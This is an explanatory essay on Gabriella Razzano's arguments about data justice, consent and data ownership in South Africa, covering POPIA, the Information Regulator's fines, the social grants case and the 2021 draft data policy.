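# Gabriella Razzano on data justice and data governance for African states

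## Gabriella Razzano's work and the data laws it addresses

Gabriella Razzano is a South African lawyer and researcher who writes about how African states should govern data. Much of her work concerns people who have little choice about giving the state their details because they need a grant, medical care or an identity document from it. She asks whether consent can protect them, whether policy should aim at owning data or at controlling it, and how the people whom data describes can share in what others gain from it. South Africa and the African Union already have law on personal data, and her arguments are easier to judge with an understanding of what that law covers and what it leaves out.

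### Career

Razzano studied law and sociology at the University of Cape Town and clerked for Justice Yacoob of the Constitutional Court, South Africa's highest court. She then worked at the Open Democracy Advice Centre, a legal non-profit that focused on protecting whistleblowers. An early Open Government Partnership profile lists her as the centre's head of research, with a particular interest in access to information. She later became its executive director.

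Razzano did most of her work on data governance as a senior research fellow at Research ICT Africa, a think tank on digital policy and regulation founded by Alison Gillwald. According to her profile at the Atlantic Fellows for Social and Economic Equity, she worked there on data governance, digital identity and privacy, and the regulation of digital economies in southern Africa. The think tank's research is meant to give African governments their own evidence to replace borrowed assumptions. Its funders have included Canada's and Sweden's development agencies, the Gates Foundation and the German agency GIZ.

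She is now executive director of OpenUp, a civic technology organisation in Cape Town that she co-founded and that was originally called Code for South Africa. The World Summit Award, which recognised OpenUp in 2023, described several of its tools: a free online archive of government gazettes, a site that explains public budgets, and a calculator that compares a domestic worker's pay with basic living costs. Razzano is also a doctoral fellow in the Trust Programme at WISER, a social research institute at the University of the Witwatersrand, according to her Civic Tech Africa speaker profile. Her profiles do not date these posts.

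Razzano's biographies consistently credit her with helping to draft two regional instruments, the African Declaration on Internet Rights and Freedoms and a model law that African states can adapt when they legislate on access to information. Her WISER profile adds the African Data Policy Framework, and a SSUNGA77 conference biography refers more precisely to the African Union's draft of it. The African Union credits Research ICT Africa with financial and technical support for the framework. Razzano's contribution to the draft does not make her the author of the final text, which represents the African Union's position.

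### Data protection, data governance and data justice

Data protection rules limit how organisations collect, use and share personal data, which is information about an identifiable person. Data governance covers all the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use, share and benefit from data, whether personal or not.

Suppose a health department removes the names from a million clinic records and gives the file to a company, which uses it to build a diagnostic product. If nobody can re-identify the patients, South Africa's data protection statute does not apply to the file. Even a perfectly enforced privacy law would not settle the data governance questions of whether the department should have handed over the file, what it should have asked for in return, and whether its own clinics can afford the product.

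Data justice supplies a standard for judging those answers. Razzano takes the term from Linnet Taylor, a scholar of data governance at Tilburg University, who set it out in *What Is Data Justice?* (2017). Taylor defined it as fairness in the way people become visible, and in how others represent and treat them, as a result of the digital data they produce. Her account has three parts:

- **Visibility.** People need privacy, but they also need to appear in the data that governments plan with. A child without a registered birth has plenty of privacy and may have no school place.
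- **Engagement with technology.** People should share in the benefits of data, and should also be free to decide which technologies they use and on what terms.
- **Non-discrimination.** People should be able to identify and challenge bias in how others use data, and someone should have the duty of preventing it.

The first part contains a tension between being seen and being left alone, and the second a tension between taking part and staying out. Privacy law has traditionally protected people's interest in being left alone and staying out. Razzano makes a similar point on her Atlantic Fellows page when she explains her interest in inequality. She says debate about equality online has often stopped at equal access to the internet, while "the inequalities that exist in the physical world perpetuate themselves online, too".

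### How South Africa's data protection law works

The President signed the *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013*, known as POPIA, in November 2013. Most of its working provisions took effect only on 1 July 2020, and organisations then had a year to comply. The Act covers public and private bodies, and it protects the "personal information" of companies and other legal persons as well as living people.

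Whoever decides why and how to process personal information is the "responsible party" and must meet eight conditions. The first makes that party accountable for meeting the others. The party must have a lawful ground for processing and collect no more information than its purpose requires. It must define that purpose in advance and reuse the information only in ways compatible with that purpose. It must also take reasonable steps to keep the information accurate, tell people what it is collecting and why, secure what it holds, and let the data subject (the person the data is about) see and correct it.

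Consent is one lawful ground among six. The Act defines it as a "voluntary, specific and informed expression of will" that permits the processing, and the responsible party has to prove that it obtained it. The grounds differ in how much power they leave to the data subject:

| Lawful ground under section 11 | What the data subject can do |
|---|---|
| The data subject consents | Withdraw consent at any time |
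| A contract with the data subject makes the processing necessary | No general right to object |
| The law obliges the responsible party to process the information | No general right to object |
| The processing protects a legitimate interest of the data subject | Object on reasonable grounds, unless legislation provides for the processing |
| A public body needs the information to perform a public law duty | Object on reasonable grounds, unless legislation provides for the processing |
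| The responsible party, or a third party that receives the information, has a legitimate interest in the processing | Object on reasonable grounds, unless legislation provides for the processing |

The third and fifth rows matter most for anyone who depends on the state. An agency that pays grants under a statute can usually process an applicant's data on the basis of its legal duties, without consent. In that case, refusing consent or withdrawing it later does not stop the processing. So the critique of consent, if it is right, does not by itself show that POPIA is flawed, because POPIA never made consent the only ground for processing. But it does raise the question of what protects the applicant instead.

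The other conditions still apply, which is part of the answer. Writing about companies in *Privacy Day 2026 Moving beyond the consent myth under POPIA* (2026), the law firm Werksmans noted that an organisation relying on its legitimate interests must still limit what it collects, give meaningful notice and keep the information secure. Notice under the Act includes whether supplying the information is mandatory and what happens to a person who declines. A grant applicant may therefore receive accurate notice but still have no choice.

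The Act is stricter about sensitive information, such as health, race, political persuasion and biometrics. It prohibits processing this information unless an exception applies, and consent is again only one of the exceptions. Exceptions can be broad. For example, a responsible party may process biometric information that it has obtained "in accordance with the law", which gives a state identity system considerable freedom. The Act does not apply to public bodies' national security and criminal justice work, to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. The Information Regulator, which oversees the Act, may also exempt a responsible party from a condition where the public interest substantially outweighs the intrusion. That public interest can include a public body's important economic and financial interests.

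Data subjects can ask what information a body holds about them, request its correction or deletion, and learn of a breach that exposes it. Section 71 relates to Taylor's third part. It restricts decisions with legal or otherwise substantial effects that rest solely on automated profiling, for example of a person's creditworthiness, health or conduct. The restriction has exceptions for some contracts and for cases where a law or code of conduct specifies protective measures. Under the contract exception, the person must have a chance to make representations, and enough information about the system's logic to do so, unless they got what they asked for. The section would seem not to cover a system that makes recommendations to an official who then decides, since the decision is not solely automated.

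The Act's list of rights does not give data subjects a share in the value of their data. It also does not include data portability, the ability to move one's data from one service to another.

Section 72 allows information to leave South Africa if the recipient is subject to a law, a binding agreement or binding corporate rules that protect it adequately. Information may also leave if the data subject consents or if certain contracts make the transfer necessary. A transfer without consent is also allowed if it benefits the data subject, asking them is not practicable, and they would probably agree. The section does not require anyone to store data in South Africa.

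Any person may complain to the Regulator, which has to help complainants put their case in writing. A data subject can also sue for damages, or ask the Regulator to sue, without proving intent or negligence. This remedy is strong on paper, but the defences are generous and include the plaintiff's consent and a plea that compliance was not reasonably practicable.

### The Information Regulator and its fines

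The Regulator is independent, answers to the National Assembly, and oversees access to information as well as data protection. It can summon witnesses, search premises under a warrant, assess a body's compliance on its own initiative and comment on proposed legislation. After an investigation it may serve an enforcement notice, which orders a body to take specified steps or stop processing. It may also serve an infringement notice, which carries a fine of up to R10 million. Fines go to the National Revenue Fund, not to the people affected.

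The two notices normally come in that order because Parliament drafted the Act so that a fine requires an alleged offence. Breaching the eight conditions is not in itself an offence, but ignoring an enforcement notice is. A body that breaks the law but complies with an enforcement notice in time therefore usually cannot be fined. The Regulator's chairperson, Pansy Tlakula, told reporters that "the weakness in POPIA is the grace period" (Mzekandaba, 2026, *POPIA grace period limits regulator's fines*).

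The results so far are modest. The two largest fines, of R5 million each, went to the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development in July 2023 and the Department of Basic Education in December 2024. Tlakula said the high-value fines had not materialised because public bodies had challenged them in court. The Electoral Commission and a private laboratory company, Lancet, each paid R100,000. Blouberg Local Municipality published a staff member's information on its website and then ignored both notices, so the Information Regulator (2026) went to the High Court to enforce a fine of R500,000. The judge halved the fine because the breach affected one person, the municipality had since removed the information, and it had no earlier violations.

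The education case concerns the publication of school-leaving results in newspapers, listed by examination number. The Regulator's list of *Media Statements* shows that it commended the department in November 2022 for obtaining consent from candidates. In the later dispute, the Pretoria High Court set aside both the enforcement notice and the fine, according to Juta's *Data Privacy Roundup for 2026 Q2* (2026). It also refused leave to appeal, and the Regulator has since applied to the Supreme Court of Appeal.

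In October 2026, the Regulator fined First National Bank R1 million without first having to give it a grace period. A fault in the bank's mobile app had exposed the details of 88 home loan applicants to 696 people, as Mzekandaba (2026) reported in *FNB issued with R1m fine for POPIA violation*. The exposed details included account numbers for nine of the applicants. Serious mishandling of account numbers is an offence in its own right under section 105, so the Regulator could fine the bank at the same time as it ordered corrections. There is no equivalent offence for exposing a grant recipient's medical history.

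That asymmetry matters more because, by the Regulator's own assessment, public bodies comply less well than private ones. *The regulator is watching* (2026), Werksmans' account of the Regulator's August briefing, reports this assessment and more than 8,000 notifications of security breaches since enforcement began. The Regulator wants Parliament to allow immediate fines, but this is only a proposal for now. Even if Parliament agrees, a fine on a government department would move public money from one state account to another.

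New regulations have improved access more than deterrence. Since 17 April 2025, responsible parties have had to accept objections free of charge through channels that include SMS and WhatsApp (Power Law Africa, 2025). The same amendments require the Regulator to assist complainants in languages other than English, according to Juta's *Understanding the Amended POPIA Regulations* (2025). These changes help people with a cheap phone and no lawyer, although an easier way to object is little use where legislation has removed the right to object. Separate rules on health information took effect on 6 March 2026 and apply to insurers and medical schemes, among others. Moonstone (2026) described them as a guide to how certain organisations must process such information.

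### African regional law before 2022

The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which African states adopted in 1981, contains no express right to privacy, unlike most other major human rights treaties. The omission has left room for communal readings of the Charter, but it also meant that data protection in Africa had to develop through other instruments. West African states adopted a binding act on personal data in 2010 through their regional bloc, ECOWAS, and southern African states produced a model law soon afterwards.

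The continent-wide treaty is the African Union Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, usually called the Malabo Convention, which was adopted in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in June 2014. It covers electronic transactions, cybercrime and personal data, and requires each party to set up an independent data protection authority. Its consent rules differ from POPIA's in form but leave public bodies with much the same freedom. The convention makes consent the starting point, then lets states waive it where processing is necessary for a legal obligation, a public interest task, a contract or the protection of the data subject's fundamental interests.

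The Malabo Convention, Africa's data protection treaty, needed fifteen ratifications to take effect, and collecting them took almost nine years. It was not yet in force when the African Union endorsed its Data Policy Framework in February 2022. It took effect on 8 June 2023. The convention binds only the states that ratify it, and South Africa was not among the first fifteen.

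## Why individual consent does not protect people who depend on the state

POPIA does not generally require consent at a grant office, so consent decides very little there. In *Understanding the Theory of Collective Rights*, a short concept note for Research ICT Africa, Razzano objects more broadly to treating privacy as a bargain that each person strikes alone. The note's first page is dated February 2020, but she cites her own work from November of that year, and the think tank's suggested citation is Razzano (2021).

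### The privacy paradox

Studies often find that people say they care about privacy but give their details away for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox and explain it in two ways. According to the "behaviour valuation argument", people's conduct reveals what they think, so someone who hands over a contact list to use a free app cannot value privacy much. According to the "behaviour distortion argument", people do value privacy but act irrationally, or at odds with what they want. A lawmaker who believes the first argument has little reason to intervene, while one who believes the second might try to help people choose better.

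Daniel Solove, an American scholar of privacy law, denies that the privacy paradox exists. In Razzano's account of his 2020 paper, he argues that one decision about one piece of data is weak evidence of a person's general attitude to privacy. He also argues that people don't give up all their privacy in such an exchange, because many protections remain. Solove blames the failures on "privacy self-management", the expectation that individuals will look after their own data through inadequate processes.

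Razzano accepts this and adds two objections. Calling a decision irrational assumes the person had a viable alternative and roughly equal bargaining power. A mother who would lose a child support grant by refusing to give her fingerprints has neither. The paradox also treats any harm as individual, which suggests that a personal remedy is enough. Razzano thinks groups and whole societies can be harmed too.

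### The social grants case

Razzano's main example is South Africa's cash grant system. In the 1990s, a government committee recommended that the state centralise grants and outsource payment to private companies, though it was sceptical about using biometrics to verify people. In *Beneficial Visibility*, a later paper written as director of OpenUp, Razzano reports that over about eighteen months from March 2012, 18.9 million mostly poor residents queued at government facilities to give their personal details, a photograph, a full set of fingerprints and a voice recording.

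The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) chose a private company, Cash Paymaster Services, to distribute the grants in 2012, largely because the company could handle biometrics. *AI4D* (Razzano 2021), a paper on digital and biometric identity, dates the arrangement to "early 2000", but the 2012 date in the concept note fits the enrolment drive. SASSA had wanted to collect biometrics itself, but once the contract was in place, it left the work to the company and regarded collecting them itself as duplication.

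A losing bidder challenged the tender, and the Constitutional Court declared it invalid in 2013. The company went on paying grants because SASSA was not ready to take over. When the contract was about to end and SASSA still had no replacement, Black Sash, an organisation that works with grant recipients, went to the same court to ensure that grants would still be paid. The case also raised the question of who owns grant data. SASSA moved distribution in-house in 2018, in partnership with the Post Office. Recipients then had to change their payment cards, and 65% queued for half an hour or more.

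Other subsidiaries of the company's parent, Net1, had allegedly used recipients' personal data to sell them overpriced products and policies, which drove them further into debt. Razzano concludes that neither law nor practice had adequately protected the data.

A recipient could not have changed any of this by refusing consent. Even after the country's highest court ruled, recipients were still dealing with the same company for years. But the case supports collective rights less clearly, because recipients most obviously lacked ordinary data protection. The alleged misuse happened before POPIA's working provisions took effect, and an enforced rule against reusing data for incompatible purposes would have addressed the sales directly.

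The choice narrowed further after the pandemic, when a pilot added facial recognition to the checks for one grant. According to Razzano, the pilot caused particular trouble for people without the newer Smart ID card, although the old paper identity book is still legally valid.

### How many people depend on grants

Razzano writes that 45.2% of South African households depended on grants in 2018, which made over 17 million people reliant on the state. In Stats SA's *General Household Survey, 2018*, 45.2% is the share of households with any income from grants. Grants were the main source of income for only 19.9%, and 64.8% had income from salaries, so at least a tenth of households had both. "Depend" is therefore too strong for some of the 45.2%, although a family whose wages run out before the end of the month may depend on a grant that is not its main income. The 17 million figure is better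 supported, since 31% of a population of roughly 57 million benefited from a grant.

Dependence has grown since then. Stats SA's *StatsSA releases General Household Survey 2024* reports that the special COVID-19 grant raised the share of people receiving grants from 30.9% in 2019 to 40.1% in 2024. Erasmus's *How grants sustain half of SA households* reports that in 2025 grants reached 50.6% of households and were the main income of 24.4%.

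Razzano also cites a 2018 Research ICT Africa study by Alison Gillwald and colleagues, in which fewer than 20% of internet users said they used e-government services. A little over half the population was online at the time, so this was about one person in ten. Razzano infers that few South Africans are used to dealing with the state online by choice. The inference is reasonable, but poor or scarce online services would produce the same figure, so it is better evidence that people are unfamiliar with dealing with the state online than that they are powerless.

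### Why people may want the state to see them

Razzano does not think collecting grant data is inherently unfair. Apartheid excluded people partly by leaving them out of the state's records, and lacking identity documents has historically been one of the biggest barriers to getting a grant. Handing over fingerprints without protest can therefore be, in the concept note's words, "a legitimate response to a history of exclusion through invisibility".

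The exclusion continues today. Razzano (2021), in *Digital Identity in South Africa*, a case study of the national identity system, reports that birth registration is tied to the parents' status, so the system fails many children of non-citizens, along with abandoned children, Khoisan people and communities along the borders.

Everyone else is required to be visible to the state, because anyone who has turned 16 must apply for an identity card. An official who learns that someone has not applied must ask them in writing to do so within seven days. Ignoring the request is a crime punishable by up to twelve months in prison, though Razzano found no sign that the state often prosecutes. The card's thirteen-digit number also reveals more than it needs to, because it encodes the holder's date of birth, sex and citizenship status. The Department of Home Affairs has proposed replacing it with a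 random number.

Since Razzano concedes that recipients have good reasons to enrol in the grants system, her objection must be that they had no say over its terms, such as which companies could see the data and what those companies could do with it, rather than that they would have refused to enrol. Her later idea of "beneficial visibility" starts from this objection. By this she means that people and communities should be able to make themselves only as visible as they need to be to get a benefit, and that they must actually receive it.

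### The case for treating privacy as collective

Razzano first draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capabilities approach, which holds that a right is of little use to someone without the means to exercise it, including a place to bring a claim and the resources to pursue it. To assess a grant applicant's right to object in this way, we would ask whether she knows what information SASSA holds about her, can afford the trip to an office, and can feed her children during a long dispute.

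Razzano also argues that one person's disclosure can expose other people. She quotes the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who compared data privacy to air quality or safe drinking water, which no society can secure through millions of individual choices. Suppose a lender has the spending records of half the grant recipients in a township. It can probably work out when the other half run short of money and advertise to them then, even though they never gave it any data. Razzano's own example is the registration of refugees and migrants, where classifying people as a group can put the whole group at risk.

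This is the strongest reason to go beyond individual consent, but the grants case is a poor example of it. The alleged harm was debt, which fell on many people individually. They needed a way to act together, which is different from needing a right they hold as a group.

The third strand comes from African debates about privacy. Many scholars have argued that the drafters of the African Charter left out privacy because they thought it too individualistic for communal societies. Razzano responds with ubuntu, the idea that people are human through other people. Following the technology scholar Sabelo Mhlambi, she argues that ubuntu adapts the idea of privacy rather than excluding it, because privacy also protects a person's standing among others.

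Other African scholarship supports Razzano in rejecting the old explanation that Africans do not value privacy. *The Muddle that is Africa and Privacy*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, argues that this notion rests on a narrow understanding of communal life. Mujib Jimoh goes further and argues that privacy existed in communal pre-colonial societies, but he defines privacy as an individual condition. If he is right, African tradition gives no obvious reason to put the group's privacy ahead of the individual's.

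South African case law gives Razzano a more practical reason to look for a new foundation for privacy. In *Bernstein v Bester* (1996), Justice Ackermann of the Constitutional Court held that privacy is strongest in a person's intimate sphere and becomes open to limitation as they enter into relationships outside it. Applying for a grant falls well outside that sphere, so on this reading the constitutional protection is weakest where a poor person has to reveal most. Razzano would rather ground privacy in dignity, which does not weaken when someone deals with the government.

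### What is left when consent is not required

Razzano defends her focus on consumer bargains by saying that they shaped data protection law, which also applies to the state. But much of her critique does not apply to a grant agency, because the agency can rely on its legal duties instead of consent to process personal data.

One of the agency's remaining duties under POPIA is minimality, which limits how much personal information it may collect. In the identity case study, Razzano welcomes this rule as a check on mission creep, the gradual spread of a system into new uses. *Beneficial Visibility* calls it insufficient because it binds the agency without putting the data subject's interests at the centre. SASSA can decide that preventing fraud requires a face scan without having to ask recipients whether a less intrusive check would do.

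These duties also depend on agencies being able to fulfil them. Home Affairs wrote in 2020 that "dumping the department's data on other government systems" was contrary to POPIA.

The pandemic was a harder test of individual consent. Under regulations of 2 April 2020, health authorities could obtain location data from phone companies, without a court order, for anyone they reasonably suspected of having COVID-19 or having been in contact with someone who did. In *Privacy and the pandemic*, Razzano rejects the common view that public health required people to give up privacy. She asks whether the measure was lawful, necessary and proportionate, and who could check that it was.

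The authorities could use the contact-tracing data only to combat the virus, and a retired Constitutional Court judge, Kate O'Regan, received weekly reports. But she had no automatic access to the database, and the regulations gave the Information Regulator no role. The state had until six weeks after the national disaster ended to notify the people it had traced. Consent would have been a poor substitute for better oversight. Singapore's voluntary tracing app reached about 20% of the population, but one study estimated that such an app needs at least 65% to work.

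Razzano (2020) criticizes the government more harshly in *Digital hegemonies for COVID-19*, arguing that it prioritized expansive powers it could not use effectively and that its deference to large technology companies was a sign of things to come.

GovChat, a private company whose chatbot let people apply for the COVID-19 grant, mostly over WhatsApp, fits that prediction. The Department of Social Development told Parliament that GovChat had signed an agreement not to use applicants' data for anything else, a protection recipients seem not to have had in 2012. Then WhatsApp tried to remove GovChat from its platform for serving several departments through one account, and GovChat had to obtain an interdict from the Competition Tribunal to stay on. In Razzano's account, a dispute between two companies over terms of use could have closed a route to a welfare payment. Applicants had no say in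 those terms or in the agreement that protected their data.

### How collective rights can go wrong

The main objection to Razzano's alternative is that governments can also invoke collective rights. Lubin (2023), in *Collective Data Rights and Their Possible Abuse*, borrows the term "unjust collectivities" from the political theorist Michael Freeman. A group right requires someone to decide who belongs to the group, and whoever decides can exclude the people the right was meant to protect. Lubin's starkest example is China, which invokes the collective claims of sovereignty and non-interference while it tracks Uyghurs through face images, iris scans and DNA samples.

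He also worries about losing the minimum that individual rights set for everyone. If each society may set its own terms for data, outsiders lose their basis for criticising a bad regime. This concern is especially relevant in South Africa, where colonial and apartheid governments used identity systems to sort people into groups and control them.

The best reply is that Razzano wants to keep individual rights. She objects to self-management as the "sole (or chief)" model of protection, and she calls for better access to data protection authorities alongside collective mechanisms. Lubin reaches a similar conclusion, favoring collective rights that supplement individual ones. Most of his examples also involve states claiming to be the collective, whereas Razzano wants to strengthen people bargaining with the state.

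That answers the charge in principle, but it does not settle who speaks for several million grant recipients when they disagree. For example, a majority might accept face scans for faster payment, while the system keeps failing to match the faces of a minority. The minority would need individual rights against their own representatives, as well as reasons for individual decisions. One COVID-19 grant recipient whom Razzano quotes could not tell whether a missed payment was her own fault or SASSA's, and she could not have found out from a collective agreement.

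### Who would run a data trust

As a remedy, Razzano proposes a data trust or a similar stewardship, in which a trustee manages people's data rights and has a duty to act in their interest. In *Beneficial Visibility* she says any such mechanism should serve both individual and collective interests, let people withdraw permission as well as give it, and tell them enough about the system and its benefits to take part meaningfully. Ideally, they would also have a say in the results. A trust could check that an agency was following the law and negotiate benefits such as limits on the licensing of intellectual property.

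Razzano does not say who would appoint the trustee. If SASSA did, the trustee would owe the job to the agency they had to negotiate with. An election among recipients would be more legitimate but expensive, and if turnout were low, the organisation best at mobilising voters could win control of the trust. A court or the Information Regulator could appoint the trustee instead. The Regulator could also supervise the trust under its existing powers, although it already struggles to make government departments pay fines.

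Under POPIA, recipients generally cannot refuse processing that a statute requires. A trustee acting for millions of them could not refuse it either, because the trustee can exercise only the rights they have. For a trust to bargain with SASSA, Parliament would have to oblige SASSA to consult the trust or give the trust power to block new uses of the data.

Razzano calls data trusts promising but gives no example of one that has negotiated with a welfare agency, and Lubin cites the legal scholar João Marinotti's warning that unanswered questions will hinder their adoption. The closest working model in Lubin's survey is a cooperative called Driver's Seat. Its members, drivers for companies such as Uber, pooled their driving data through an app, and the cooperative sold mobility data to city agencies and shared the profits. The drivers joined voluntarily and had data that buyers wanted, whereas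 grant recipients did not choose to enrol and SASSA already has their fingerprints.

A more modest steward could start without new legislation. POPIA allows any person to complain to the Regulator, so an organisation such as Black Sash could bring complaints on behalf of recipients who don't have the time or money to do it themselves.

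## Control of data rather than ownership of it

In a 2021 policy brief for the Mandela Institute, part of the law school at the University of the Witwatersrand, Razzano argued that policy should aim at control of data rather than ownership. By control she meant the practical ability to see data, move it, use it and stop others from misusing it. She was responding to a South African government proposal, made in April of that year, to turn data into property owned by the country. If grant recipients owned their data instead, they might have something to bargain with, even against an agency that the law allows to collect it.

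### What the government proposed

The draft National Policy on Data and Cloud appeared in the Government Gazette (2021) on 1 April. In it, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies proposed that data generated in the country "shall be the property of South Africa", wherever the technology company was legally based. The government would act as trustee for all government data generated in the country. Data from the country's natural resources would belong jointly to the state and the private investors who had paid to generate it.

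The scope of the property claim is unclear. A separate line kept ownership and control of personal information "in line with the POPIA", but POPIA doesn't make anyone the owner. The department also admitted that it was unclear how intellectual property law would classify data produced through intellectual work. A supermarket could not have told from the draft whether the state would own the sales records behind its loyalty scheme. The trusteeship was also vague, because the department named no beneficiaries who could hold the government to its duties as trustee.

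The draft also contained rules on data localisation, which require companies to store or process data inside a country. All data identified as critical information infrastructure would have to stay in South Africa, and anyone sending citizens' data abroad would have to keep a copy in the country for law enforcement. The state would merge its publicly funded data centres into one large computing centre. It would also review its existing regulators with the aim of creating a single data regulator that reported to the minister, which could have ended the Information Regulator's independence.

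At a panel discussion in June 2021, Razzano welcomed the draft's support for open data and local innovators but said the proposed measures did not reflect it strongly enough. She suggested this was because the department had treated data as "the infrastructure for production, rather than a factor of production which requires infrastructure" (quoted in Malinga, 2021, *Several flaws in SA's draft data and cloud policy, say experts*). A government that sees data as infrastructure will naturally want to own it.

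### Why owning data differs from owning oil

Data is what economists call non-rivalrous. A clinic, a university and an insurer can all analyse the same patient records and leave them intact for the next user. The department repeated the saying that data is the new oil, but burning a barrel of oil uses it up. Razzano's brief builds on non-rivalry and adds that an owner can only partly exclude other people from data. For example, a recipient's bank and her sister still know her date of birth after the state declares the record its property. Adeleke (2022) similarly argues in *Symposium on the Economic Impacts of Data Localisation in Africa* that one person's data is so bound up with other people's that it is hard to separate out and own exclusively.

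The brief also argues that one person's data would fetch little, because most of the value of data comes from using large collections. A retailer could learn a great deal from a million recipients' spending records, but it would lose almost nothing if one recipient withheld hers, so threatening to do so would give her no leverage.

Non-rivalry alone does not rule out ownership, though. Copyright and patents exist for goods that many people can use at once, because fewer people would pay to create such goods if everyone else could copy them freely. Competitors can share a dataset without depleting it, but they may compete away the profit from it, so a company can have a sound economic reason to guard its data.

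The argument is stronger against state ownership in particular. The public gains when hospitals, researchers and small firms can use data, and state ownership alone does not ensure that they can. Research ICT Africa's *Public interest submission to DCDT* advised the department to treat data as creating value through flows, rather than as "static, exclusively controlled databases". Razzano's brief lists her as the submission's first author, but the position is the organisation's.

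### Who controls a list of donors

Razzano's legal argument draws on two cases from 2017. The first is the Black Sash litigation over grant payments, in which the Information Regulator made a submission. The Constitutional Court protected the recipients without having to decide who owned their data. It ordered that the payment contract require that the data be kept private and used only to pay grants or for other purposes that the minister approved under the welfare statute.

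In the second case, two organisations disputed ownership, and nobody made a privacy claim. The CEO SleepOut is a charity event in which business leaders donate money and spend a winter night outdoors to learn about homelessness. The Philanthropic Collection, a company, brought it to South Africa in 2015. That year's event raised over R25 million for the charity Girls & Boys Town, according to Afro-IP's *Copyright in databases* (2017). Every donor had to fill in a form on the company's website, and Mondaq's *Copyright joint ownership and databases* explains that these registrations produced a database of donors.

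Girls & Boys Town was not a beneficiary in 2016 or 2017, but it used the 2015 database to ask donors for money for an unrelated campaign. The company went to the Johannesburg High Court, claiming sole ownership of the copyright. According to Mondaq's *Sleeping out of copyright ownership*, the court had to decide whether the two organisations owned it jointly. The court upheld the company's copyright in a judgment that SAFLII, a free online library of court decisions, dates to 15 February 2017. The donors were not parties to the case, and nobody relied on privacy, perhaps because POPIA's working provisions would not take effect for more than three years.

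Under today's law, the same quarrel would look different:

| Who | What they could claim to own | What they could control |
|---|---|---|
| The donors | Nothing, as far as their personal details go | They could find out who holds their details, correct them and refuse further appeals |
| The company | Copyright in the database | It could decide who may copy the database, but could use the details only as POPIA allows |
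| The charity | Nothing, unless a contract gave it a share or a licence | It could ask donors for their details itself |
| The state | Nothing under current law, but possibly the whole database under the 2021 draft | It could enforce POPIA through the Information Regulator |

POPIA's definition of direct marketing includes asking someone for a donation. A donor could therefore tell the charity to stop writing to her, whoever owned the copyright. She could also give the charity her address again, and the company could not prevent her. In 2017, the court's answer depended on who had compiled the database, so it made no difference whether a donor wanted the charity's emails.

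State ownership would not have helped either group of donors. The government would have acquired a list it had no obvious lawful reason to use, and would probably have faced a constitutional dispute with the company. Jooste argues in *Driving openness* (2022) that the Constitution's property clause protects copyright against expropriation.

### South African scholars who say data can be owned

*Philanthropic Collection* is an awkward case for Razzano because the court enforced ownership. It supports the view that ownership can be the wrong question, but does not show that nobody can own a collection of data.

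Jooste, a legal scholar at Stellenbosch University, is as critical of the draft as Razzano is, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks the department overlooked existing private owners. In his account, copyright covers even a mundane database if the compiler used some judgement, skill and labour to select and arrange its contents. If a computer generated the database, the copyright belongs to whoever made the arrangements for its creation. The compiler can own the copyright even if they obtained the information unlawfully.

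Donrich Thaldar, a law professor at the University of KwaZulu-Natal, goes beyond copyright. He and his colleagues have argued that someone can own a particular digital file under South African common law, while the people it describes keep their privacy rights. This challenges Razzano's economics more directly, because two copies of a patient register are separate files even though they contain the same facts, and a hospital can easily keep strangers away from its own copy. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Harmonizing Africa's Data Governance Challenges and Solutions* (2023) similarly criticizes the African Union's data framework for dismissing ownership of raw data without citing any authority and for confusing it with intellectual property.

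So Razzano would be wrong to say that South African law does not allow for data ownership. Her advice about what policy should aim for is more defensible, because the owners in these theories are rarely the people the data describes. Jooste states that users have no property right in their personal information. If files can have owners, the most likely owner of a grants database is whoever created it, which in 2012 may well have been the payment contractor.

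If Parliament instead made data subjects the owners of their data, someone who urgently needs money might sell it for very little. This would make the problem with consent worse, because a sale is harder to undo than consent is to withdraw.

### Paying for data to train AI

In note 28 of the brief, Razzano correctly expected artificial intelligence to raise the value of proprietary access to data. In May 2025, the New York Times agreed to let Amazon use its articles, including to train AI models, and the Wall Street Journal later reported that Amazon would pay $20 million to $25 million a year. Owners who can exclude others from their data can evidently sell access to it. In *IP and Data Rights in Africa's Digital Economy*, Dakacha (2025) argues more generally, from case studies of South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria, that strong intellectual property protection attracts investment in technology.

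Licensing deals of this kind weaken the claim that the benefit of data comes from its flow rather than from excluding others, but they weaken the claim about individuals less. If the law allowed it and an AI company paid $25 million a year for the records of the 17 million South Africans who received grants in 2018, an equal share would be about $1.50 per person per year. The whole sum might be worth negotiating over collectively, but owning their own records would not make any of the recipients noticeably less poor.

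### What control requires

POPIA already gives data subjects some control through the rights of access, correction and deletion. A right to portability, which the Act leaves out, would give them more. A shopkeeper with five years of mobile payment records could use it to show a new lender that her business is sound, but she would also need interoperability, so that the lender's system could read the exported records. Adeleke recommends both portability and interoperability to limit the power of dominant data firms.

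Portability can help a shopkeeper change lenders, but it does much less for people who depend on the state, such as grant recipients, who have no alternative to SASSA. It could even make recipients more vulnerable to lenders. Adeleke describes Kenyan lenders whose software searches borrowers' phones to judge their creditworthiness, and many borrowers end up deep in debt. If recipients could export their grant histories, lenders might demand them and treat a refusal as a bad sign. A right to move data therefore has to come with limits on who may ask for the data.

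The rights of access and erasure matter more at a grant office, although they too have limits. A recipient can ask which outside companies have received her fingerprints, but she usually can't have the fingerprints erased while the agency needs them for its legal duties.

Control also depends on institutions. United Nations University's *Africa's next move* describes African governments that collect large amounts of tax data but leave most of it unused because they lack the infrastructure to analyse it. These governments already hold the data, so declaring ownership of it would not help them use it. Since 2015, the university has built secure research data labs in South Africa, Uganda and Zambia to address the problem. Jooste adds that computing centres need software, which in Africa is usually imported and carries licence fees. Research ICT Africa's submission asked for more funding for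 data-intensive university research, so that the country could train people who would then train others.

### Tax and redistribution

In the brief, Razzano recommends taxation to states that want revenue from data. A state that owned its citizens' data would still have to find buyers, agree a price and cut off companies that refused to pay, though many of them would already have copies. A tax on profits avoids these problems and collects money after someone has processed a large collection of data, which is when, in Razzano's account, most of the value arises.

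Collecting the tax is difficult. The department noted in its draft that companies can do business with South Africans' data without an office in the country, which makes it hard to establish where they earn their revenue. It also worried that the tax would discourage investment, since multinationals look for favourable tax regimes. A country that imposes such a tax alone may not raise much revenue from it.

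Razzano also argues in the brief that data justice must include economic redistribution as well as rights. Rights to see, correct and delete data do not change who profits from it. For example, if a company built a diagnostic product from patients' de-identified records, even full compliance with POPIA would not help those patients afford it.

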